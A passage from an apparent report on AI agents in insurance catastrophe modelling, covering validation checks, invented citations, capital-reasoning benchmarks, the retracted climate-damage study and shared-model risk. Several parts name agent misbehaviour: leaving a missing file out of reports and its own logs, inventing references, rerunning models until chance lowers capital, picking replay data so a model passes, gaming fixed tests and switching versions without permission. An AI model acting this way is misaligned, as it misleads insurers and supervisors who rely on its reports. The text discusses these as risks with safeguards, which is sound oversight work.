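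### Missing files and invented sources

The data agent may not report the problem. An insurer can instruct it to report anything that blocks its work, such as a missing file, but the limit on filled-in elevations described earlier would stop the run even if the agent reported nothing.

Agents may also justify their choices with sources that don't exist. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on questions people had asked a climate chatbot, using marking guides that climate scientists helped write. The best models matched or exceeded people with PhD-level knowledge, but between 10% and 25% of the references were invented.

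The models in that test, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. They also had no web search, which an insurer's agent would normally have, so the invention rate is probably lower today. The danger for an insurer is that an agent can explain a damage curve expertly but cite poor evidence for it, and someone who reads the expert explanation is unlikely to suspect the footnote.

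If an agent supports its choice of flood model with 20 references, and each has an independent 10% chance of being invented, the chance that all 20 are real is only 12%. Software can check whether each reference exists, but somebody still has to check whether a real paper supports the claim. Huebscher and colleagues found that their automated checker could not access up to half of the sources, for example because of paywalls.

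### Replaying floods that have already happened

An insurer with good records of a past flood can run that flood through the catastrophe model and compare the result with the claims it paid. Suppose a flood in 2014 damaged 300 of the low-lying homes. With the false elevations, the model might show 280 of them staying dry. The insurer would then know that something was wrong, even if it hadn't suspected the elevations.

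Testing a catastrophe model by replaying past events works only where claims records exist. *Leveraging physical climate risk data* (2025), from the NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors, lists the lack of detailed, consistent data on past losses among the main gaps in the field. The result can also depend on which weather record is used. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of forecasting models could reverse when they changed only the dataset they treated as the truth. An agent that picks the historical dataset for a replay could therefore influence whether the model passes.

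Modellers often tune a model to the same famous events that insurers later use to test it, so a good result is weaker evidence that the model works. In a stricter test, based on the method of Sun and colleagues, the modeller would remove the worst known floods from the tuning data, rebuild the model, and see whether it could still produce floods of that size. This takes much more work than a replay, so it makes more sense for the vendor to do it once than for each insurer to repeat it.

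Modellers can simulate storms worse than any on record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the atmospheric conditions in which Hurricane Fiona developed in 2022. In the resulting simulation, Fiona turned west towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They created similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes, and they list insurance as one possible use.

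An insurer could run such a storm through its portfolio to look for dangerous accumulation. But the method doesn't give the storm's yearly probability, so it can't show whether a supposed 1-in-200-year loss is really a 1-in-100-year loss.

### Changing the model or the inputs

The Los Angeles comparison suggests that checking a catastrophe model against a second one would raise a very large number of alarms. If two models normally disagree about most individual properties, a disagreement about any one of them is weak evidence of an error.

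Comparing how the two models' results change from year to year should work better. In the running example, the false elevations lower the estimated 1-in-200-year loss by 43%. If a second model with its own source of elevations shows no fall, the insurer has a good reason to investigate.

The most useful check for gaps in property data is probably a sensitivity test, which shows how much the result depends on each uncertain input. The insurer could lower all 1,000 filled-in elevations by a metre and run the flood model again. If the 1-in-200-year loss rose from $50 million to $80 million, the capital figure would depend heavily on the guessed elevations. If the loss hardly changed, the insurer could leave filling the gaps until later.

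A sensitivity test can be run without knowing the true elevations, and it shows which gaps in the data are worth people's time to fix. Checking 1,000 elevations on a map at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, which is worthwhile if the gap could change the tail loss by $30 million but not if it is harmless. An agent could run hundreds of these tests at little expense, and this may be one of the best uses for agents in catastrophe modelling.

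The test has two main weaknesses. It doesn't vary estimates that a supplier has presented as measurements, unless the insurer also tests measured values. It also can't reveal something the model leaves out, such as flooding from blocked drains in a model that covers only rivers.

### Learning from more places and smaller floods

None of these checks measures how often floods happen. An insurer can measure that faster by combining evidence from many places. Suppose it covers 50 river basins that flood independently, and the model gives each a 1% yearly chance of a severe flood. The insurer should expect five severe floods in a decade. If the true chance is 2%, it should expect ten. Seeing ten would favour the higher risk by about 7 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than a single basin could provide in the same time.

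The calculation assumes that the same error affects every basin. That is reasonable for an error in how the model treats rainfall, but not for a thousand false elevations beside one river. Real basins also share storms, so 50 of them provide less evidence than 50 independent basins would.

Smaller floods can help reveal local errors. If the insurer puts the chance of a minor flood at 1 in 10 each year, about 25 years without one would favour that figure over 1 in 5 by 20 to 1, compared with 295 years in the earlier example. Low-lying homes recorded as higher than they are should also produce more small claims than the model predicts. A few small claims won't establish the size of a 1-in-200-year loss, but they could prompt someone to check a map years before a severe flood.

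### Fixing versions and keeping logs

An insurer can't tell why a modelled loss has changed if the property data, the catastrophe model and the agent all changed at once. It should fix the version of each and change one at a time. State reviews in Florida and California apply to particular versions of a catastrophe model, so an agent that switched versions without permission could also cause a legal problem.

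Even an unchanged model can give different results because it simulates random years. In a table of 10,000 simulated years, about 50 should exceed the true 1-in-200-year loss, but the number varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about seven. A run with 43 such years makes that loss look like a 1-in-233-year event, while one with 57 makes it look like a 1-in-175-year event. An agent that could rerun the model at will could repeat it until chance produced a lower capital figure. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which years the software generates, prevents this.

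The insurer can also keep a small reference portfolio, perhaps 100 homes with surveyed elevations and results that people have checked. Before every real run, the agent would process this portfolio with some elevations removed, to test whether it stops or guesses. Reid and colleagues recommend retesting any agent after a software update, and a reference portfolio makes that quick enough to do every time. The insurer should vary which elevations it removes, because an agent could pass a fixed test by looking up last month's answers.

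Logs help when these tests fail. Richardson and colleagues suggest that agents could keep clearer records of inputs, model versions and assumptions than people usually do. Those records should come from the software that runs the model, not from the agent's summary, because an agent that doesn't report a missing file will also leave it out of any log it writes.

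## Do agents fail together when they allocate capital?

An insurer could take every precaution in the last section and still run short of capital at the same time as its rivals, because they all use the same flood model. Its tests would not detect this risk, since they cover only its own systems. Some people therefore think someone has to monitor the whole market, regardless of who checks the agents inside each firm. They worry about correlated error, in which many agents or firms make the same mistake because they share a model, data or scenario.

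### Ten insurers and one model

Suppose ten insurers each have a 10% chance of being undercapitalised because of an error in a catastrophe model. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more are undercapitalised at once comes from the binomial formula:

P(5 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10 ≈ 0.16%

If all ten use one model, either all of them are short of capital or none are, and the chance is 10%, about 60 times as high. The average number of undercapitalised insurers is one in both cases. A supervisor would find the same 10% risk at any single firm either way, and so could not distinguish the two markets by inspecting firms individually.

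Sharing only part of the risk is nearly as bad. Suppose half of each insurer's 10% chance of falling short comes from a fault that would hit every insurer, such as wrong elevations in a public map, and the other half comes from its own mistakes. The chance that five or more fall short at once is then just over 5%.

This matters because a market can absorb one failure more easily than five. In an earlier example, a flood left an insurer $17 million short. If that happened to one of ten insurers and the other nine covered the shortfall through a guaranty fund, each would pay about $1.9 million. If it happened to five, the remaining five would owe $17 million each, and some of them might fail too.

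Good oversight inside each firm may even give false reassurance. An underwriter who suspects that the premium on a riverside house is too low might check what rivals charge, but if they use the same model, their prices will match. Shared failure also weakens liability, because a manager whose model failed along with everyone else's can say she followed normal practice. Keynes made a similar point in 1931 when he wrote that a "sound" banker is one who, when ruined, is ruined in a conventional way along with his fellows.

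### How well language models handle capital decisions

The size of the problem depends partly on how often agents get capital decisions wrong. The most relevant recent test is *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial-risk reasoning. It tested 11 language models on 205 invented problems about credit, cash, collateral and capital, with one attempt at each problem. Of these problems, 175 involve one financial rule or a simple combination, and the other 30 are longer chains. In one of these chains, a market fall might cut the value of a firm's collateral and force it to borrow, which could then break a limit on its debt.

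| Model | All problems | Standard problems | Long chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87.3% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.4% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.9% | 82.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.0% |

The other five models, all much smaller, scored between 6% and 45%.

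The best models had little trouble with long chains. Several of the failures the researchers describe occurred when a figure had changed and the model had to apply a rule to the new one. In their example, a bank has $50 million of easily sold assets and might need to pay out $45 million in a crisis, so its liquidity ratio is 50 ÷ 45 = 111%. If a downgrade makes $8 million of the assets ineligible, the ratio falls to 42 ÷ 45 = 93%. A model that divides correctly but does not remove the $8 million will wrongly pass the bank.

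Gemini 3.1 Pro made a mistake of this kind. It correctly calculated that a borrower's chance of default under stress was 23.62%, above the monitoring threshold of 15%, but then compared the threshold with the pre-stress figure, 13.39%, and reported no breach. Phi-4, one of the smaller models, recommended asset sales that would have left a bank's core capital at 5.61% of its risk-weighted assets, when the minimum was 6%. Ordinary code that enforced the minimum would have blocked those sales. Another small model got 24 of 25 figures right, but because of the one it got wrong, a firm could pay out $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million.

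The published counts also allow a rough check on whether leading models fail on the same problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 204 problems. Claude failed 19 and Astra failed 24. If their failures were unrelated, they would have had about two in common, but they had 14. Astra solved only 5 of the 19 problems Claude failed, so a second opinion from Astra would have helped on only those 5.

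However, none of the 11 models solved 13 of the 14 problems, and the researchers say that the reference answer to at least one of these needs independent checking. If all 13 were faulty, Astra would have solved five of the six problems that Claude really failed. On this evidence, a second model could solve between 26% and 83% of Claude's real failures, which is too wide a range to settle the argument about shared errors. The strict marking also failed some answers that reached the right decision but left out a field.

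The problems are tidier than real capital decisions. Each either contains the information the model needs or should be answered by pointing out what is missing. Yousefi and colleagues did not test human experts, so we can't tell from the scores whether an insurer's finance team would do better.

There are far more experiments on agents that trade, but many are hard to rely on. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of systems that chose trades and then faced the results, mostly in simulations or on past data. Only 47 reported explicit trading costs, and only 50 reported keeping the test period properly separate from earlier data. Without that separation, an agent can appear to trade skilfully through a past market crash because it already has information about that crash.

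### Five arrangements of agents rate one bank

Firms might avoid making the same mistake if they build their agents differently enough. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez (2026), of the bank Santander's AI laboratory, compared five ways of organising agents. They wrote 50 descriptions of banks and made ten corrupted versions of each by adding contradictions, extra caveats, vague references and out-of-date figures.

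Their worked example is Banco Norte, a Spanish retail bank with adequate capital and only just enough liquid assets.

| Arrangement | Rating from clean data | Rating from corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Specialists whose findings a coordinator combines | Moderate-high | High |
| An optimist, a pessimist and an arbitrator | Moderate, negative outlook | Moderate-high |
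| A debate with a controller that can demand a stricter answer | Moderate | Heightened monitoring |
| Three analysts and a consensus | Moderate-high | High |

Given the same clean facts, the five arrangements differed by only about one step. Their results span the full range from moderate to high only when the corrupted version is included. All five became more cautious when the data got worse. Across the whole experiment, an automated judge's quality scores fell by 32% to 35% for every arrangement, so none of them offered much protection.

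The ratings for Banco Norte are one example. The data were contradictory, so caution was sensible. The false elevations would be more dangerous because they contain no visible contradiction and would make every agent less cautious.

Variation of this kind does very little to offset a shared error. Suppose ten insurers each need $75 million of capital, but false elevations lead their agents to estimate about $40 million. Suppose also that differences in design scatter the estimates with a standard deviation of $4 million. One of them would have to be almost nine standard deviations above the rest to reach the right answer by luck. Averaging the ten estimates doesn't help either:

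typical error of one estimate = √(35² + 4²) ≈ $35.2 million

typical error of the average = √(35² + 4² ÷ 10) ≈ $35.0 million

The average would also look reassuringly precise, since ten agents had come so close to agreeing.

Variation can still make firms react differently. If five investors each used one of these five arrangements and sold their Banco Norte bonds on a rating of "high", only two would sell after seeing the corrupted data. The other three would hold theirs, leaving some buyers in the market.

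### A faulty estimate in central banks' climate scenarios

The best-documented recent case of a shared faulty input involved people, not AI agents. In April 2024, Nature published "The economic commitment of climate change" by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The paper used records of past weather and economic growth to estimate how much climate change would reduce incomes. Its headline figure was a loss of $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch (2025). It projected that world output would be 19% lower by mid-century than without climate change, and about 62% lower by 2100 if emissions stayed high. A Washington Post article in the Daily Herald, *This climate study made a big error*, describes these losses as three times higher than previous estimates.

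NGFS, the network of central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that its members and private firms use to test their finances. In November 2024, it put the study's damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost output, into the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. Estimated losses rose significantly (NGFS, 2024). ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios* put global damage at two to four times the previous version's figure, depending on the scenario.

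In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang published a critique of the study. They removed one country at a time from the data and reran the analysis. Removing almost any country made little difference, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss by 2050 from 19% to 6% and the projected loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%. The study's data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000, whereas World Bank figures for the past 40 years range from a 0.2% fall to 7.7% growth.

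The cause resembled a supplier changing a file format. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The resulting mismatch with the figures from 2000 onwards looked like an economic collapse.

A second critique, by Schötz (2025) in *Matters Arising*, was that the study's results looked more certain than they were. Regional economies often rise and fall together, but the study treated them too much like independent evidence. Counting ten insurers that use the same flood model as ten independent judgements would be the same error.

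The authors corrected the Uzbek data and changed parts of their method, which lowered the estimated loss from 19% to 17% and widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. Hsiang objected to changing the method along with the data, and Schötz told Retraction Watch that the correction still ignored strong correlations between distant regions with similar economies. Nature decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They plan to submit a new version.

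The paper had passed expert review. One reviewer wrote that the results seemed too large to believe but later approved it, according to the Daily Herald. Readers then opened it more than 300,000 times, yet almost 16 months passed before anyone published a simple test that exposed the fault. Most users of a widely used number may be relying on the same check rather than on many independent ones.

NGFS posted a warning on its website in August 2025 and a fuller statement on the day of the retraction (NGFS, 2025). The statement stressed that the scenarios are not forecasts and told users to keep the retraction in mind, but did not tell them to stop using the affected results. NGFS promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on those scenarios. By late October 2026, NGFS's list of recent publications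 still included no replacement.

The fault seems to have done little damage in supervisors' own stress tests. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists six authorities that have used the scenarios, including the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan. All six had used the second, third or fourth version, so their slow adoption happened to protect them from the faulty estimates, which were added later.

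### How an agent could carry the fault into a capital figure

There is no documented case of an AI agent carrying the retracted estimates into an insurer's capital figure, so the following steps are an inference about how it could happen.

1. An agent has instructions to keep the insurer's scenarios up to date. It downloads the fifth version on the day it appears.
2. A second agent uses the projected loss of output to estimate how far the insurer's investments could fall in value.
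3. A capital agent sets aside money for that fall and sells some of the investments most exposed to it.
4. NGFS posts its warning on a web page. The first agent checks only for new data files, finds none and reports that the scenarios are current.

Suppose the insurer has $1 billion of investments, and its model assumes they lose 0.5% of their value for each 1% of lost output. With the study's headline figures in place of the scenarios' detailed ones, the result would depend heavily on which version of the analysis was right.

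| Analysis | Lost output by 2050 | Fall in the value of investments |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 19% | $95 million |
| Authors' revision | 17% | $85 million |
| Critics' version without Uzbekistan | 6% | $30 million |

The insurer would set aside $10 million too much if the authors' revision is right and $65 million too much if the critics are. Its estimate of a 1-in-200-year flood would not change, because that comes from the catastrophe model.

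Holding too much capital is expensive for one insurer but not dangerous. But if dozens of insurers and banks loaded the same faulty file, they might all sell the same investments or stop lending in the same countries. A fault that understated the capital they need would be worse, because it would leave them all short at the same time.

Human analysts could make the same mistake, and some may have. But an analyst might have heard about the retraction on the news, or put off the update until after the critiques appeared. An agent that updates immediately does without the delay that protected the six authorities.

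Blocking all the faulty figures can be difficult. NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) lists the affected results. Some refer to "Kotz-Wenz", so software could easily find and reject them. Others are the "physical" and "combined" results from an economic model called NiGEM, which a search for "Kotz-Wenz" could miss. The insurer needs a record that links each figure to the research behind it.

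With that record, an agent could check every night whether any study behind the insurer's figures had received a published critique or been retracted, which is dull work that people rarely do. It could also repeat the test that exposed the Uzbek data, removing one country at a time, whenever a new scenario arrived with its underlying data.

### Zillow's offers

Zillow, the US property company mentioned earlier, lost about $880 million in 2021 on a business that bought homes at prices set largely by an algorithm, made light repairs and resold them. In the third quarter of that year, it bought about 9,700 homes and sold about 3,000. That November, it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

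Zillow's chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Press reports at the time said managers had limited pricing staff's ability to override the algorithm so that the company could buy more homes. Shareholders who later sued alleged that the company had also raised the algorithm's valuations to win more purchases. The limits on overriding removed a useful check if staff would have lowered the offers, but if managers were raising offers, human intervention was part of the problem.

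Zillow's thousands of purchases diversified its risk much less than independent purchases would have, because the same forecasting error affected so many of them. Sellers also accepted high offers more readily than low ones, another example of the winner's curse.

However, the losses stayed mostly inside one company. Opendoor, its largest rival, used a different algorithm and kept buying. If both companies had used the same algorithm, they might have bid against each other for the same overvalued houses and then tried to sell them in the same month. But separate algorithms don't protect firms from a market-wide shock. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and house prices weakened.

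### From withdrawn insurance to tighter credit

When insurers make the same mistake about a place, they can harm people who have never been their customers. US mortgage lenders generally require home insurance, and federal law requires flood insurance for most mortgages in official high-risk flood zones, so a house that nobody will insure is very hard to buy with a mortgage.

Take a $300,000 house whose owner owes $240,000. If the flood premium rises from $1,250 to $3,750 a year, the next buyer has $2,500 a year less to spend on a mortgage. At 6% interest over 30 years, that $2,500 would have covered the yearly payments on a loan of about $35,000. Suppose the price falls by $35,000, and then to $210,000 when the last insurer leaves and only cash buyers remain.

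| Insurance | House price | Debt | Debt as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250 a year | $300,000 | $240,000 | 80% |
| $3,750 a year | $265,000 | $240,000 | 91% |
| None available | $210,000 | $240,000 | 114% |

In the last row, the bank would lose at least $30,000 if it had to repossess and sell the house. It will probably ask for larger deposits in the area or refuse to lend there. Fewer people can then buy, so prices fall further. Insurers often own mortgage bonds and the bonds of local governments, which depend on property taxes, so some of the loss can return to the insurers' balance sheets.

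If the flood risk is real, a lower property price is a useful warning, even though it hurts the owner. A faulty risk score that many insurers share is a greater worry. Owners can try other insurers if only one in ten wrongly leaves a neighbourhood, but they may be unable to get cover if all ten insurers' agents start using the same faulty score at once. Falling property prices could then seem to confirm that the area was risky, especially to a bank's agent that uses recent sales to judge its loans.

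People have already started this loop without agents. Allstate stopped selling new home policies in California in 2022, and State Farm followed in May 2023. In *When Insurers Exit*, the economists Parinitha Sastry, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that weaker insurers had replaced many of the traditional ones that left Florida. Lenders were more likely to sell mortgages on homes covered by these weaker insurers to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies. This moved part of the risk to taxpayers, and a supervisor who looked only at insurers would miss it.

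### What supervisors could do about shared models

Supervisors first need to know which firms use which models. EU financial firms already have to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, but it doesn't capture use of the NGFS scenarios, which are free to download without such a contract. A useful record would therefore cover free data as well as paid services, and include version numbers. It would also have to list the data each model uses, since two flood models that use the same elevation map will share its errors. Compiling this record costs little compared with the other remedies, and makes them all more effective.

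Supervisors could then encourage variety, though a little variety can have a surprising effect. The table shows the ten insurers split evenly among different numbers of models. Each model has an independent 10% chance of leaving its users undercapitalised.

| Models in use | Insurers per model | Chance that five or more are short | Chance that all ten are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
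| 2 | 5 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16% | Almost zero |

Moving from one model to two nearly doubles the chance that at least half the market is in trouble, because either model could fail. It also makes the collapse of the whole market a tenth as likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether, if one model fails, the five healthy insurers could take over the others' customers.

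Variety has a drawback if it pushes insurers towards worse models. If all ten used different models but each model had a 15% chance of failure, the average number of undercapitalised insurers would rise from 1 to 1.5. The chance of five or more at once would be about 1%, a tenth of the risk with one shared model. A regulator might reasonably accept that trade-off, but a single insurer has no reason to choose a worse model for the good of the market.

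Instead, a supervisor could make each insurer run a second model and hold enough capital for the higher result. If each model has a 10% chance of being too low and their errors are independent, the chance that both are too low is 1%. But if the second model succeeded in only 5 of 19 cases where the first failed, as GPT-6 Astra did with Claude's failures in the strictest reading of the benchmark, the chance would be about 7%. Catastrophe models often disagree, so using the higher result could also make insurance much more expensive. And if every insurer chose the same second model, they would again share its errors.

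A supervisor can test for common model failure without deciding which model is right. It tells every insurer to assume that its 1-in-200-year loss is, say, 50% higher than its model calculates. In the earlier example, an insurer using false elevations calculated a 1-in-200-year loss of $50 million, an average loss of $10 million and a comfortable solvency ratio of 150%. Under the test, the loss rises to $75 million and the insurer needs $65 million of capital. It has only $60 million, a ratio of 92%. The test would reveal this weakness even if nobody knew the elevations were false.

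The supervisor should add up the results across the market, because ten insurers may all be counting on the same reinsurer to pay. The 50% figure is a judgement, and a higher percentage would force insurers to hold capital against errors that may not exist.

Ordinary climate stress tests are less suited to this purpose. According to the NGFS guide, stress-testing tools depend on scenarios from broader models of the climate and the economy. A common scenario makes firms' results easy to compare, but any error in it enters every firm's test. If a supervisor had used the fifth version to test a hundred banks, all hundred tests would have contained the Uzbek error.

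Staggered execution deals with the speed of agents' reactions. Suppose ten insurers' agents each decide to sell $50 million of the same bonds, in a market that can absorb $100 million a day without a large fall in price. If they all sell on the same day, they offer five times that amount. If a rule spreads the sales evenly over five days, the market can absorb them. Each firm would still prefer to sell first, so the rule has to be compulsory.

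California already slows insurers down in a similar way. For a year after the governor declares a state of emergency for a wildfire, insurers can't refuse to renew home policies in or next to the burned area because of wildfire risk. This gives owners time, but insurers can still turn away new customers, and a long delay could leave them with losses they had correctly foreseen.

A delay helps only if someone uses it to look for mistakes. The Uzbek error took almost 16 months to find, so five days would not have been enough. For scenarios, staggered adoption might be better, with some firms keeping the old version for a year while others test the new one. Firms on the old version would miss any improvements, but the whole market would not switch to a faulty version at once.

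### Human-run firms also herd

Sceptics can fairly reply that people have long failed together by relying on the same information. Before Hurricane Andrew, many insurers relied on the same kind of historical data. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks around the world bought mortgage securities relying on ratings from a few agencies. People also wrote, reviewed and adopted the climate study. A rule that applied only to AI agents would have prevented none of these mistakes, so supervisors should map shared data and models whether or not an agent uses them.

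Agents could still make herding worse by removing some of the disagreement and delay that slow people down. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report in *Noise* (2021) that when two underwriters at one insurance company priced the same case, their premiums typically differed by 55%. Such variation is expensive for the company and unfair to its customers, but across a whole market it keeps people from all offering the same wrong price or leaving the same neighbourhood on the same day.

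It is unclear how much of that protection agents would remove. Nobody seems to have compared a market of insurers run by agents with one run by people, using the same faulty data. Researchers could do so in a simulation by giving both groups the false elevations and measuring how many insurers ran short of capital and how quickly they withdrew.
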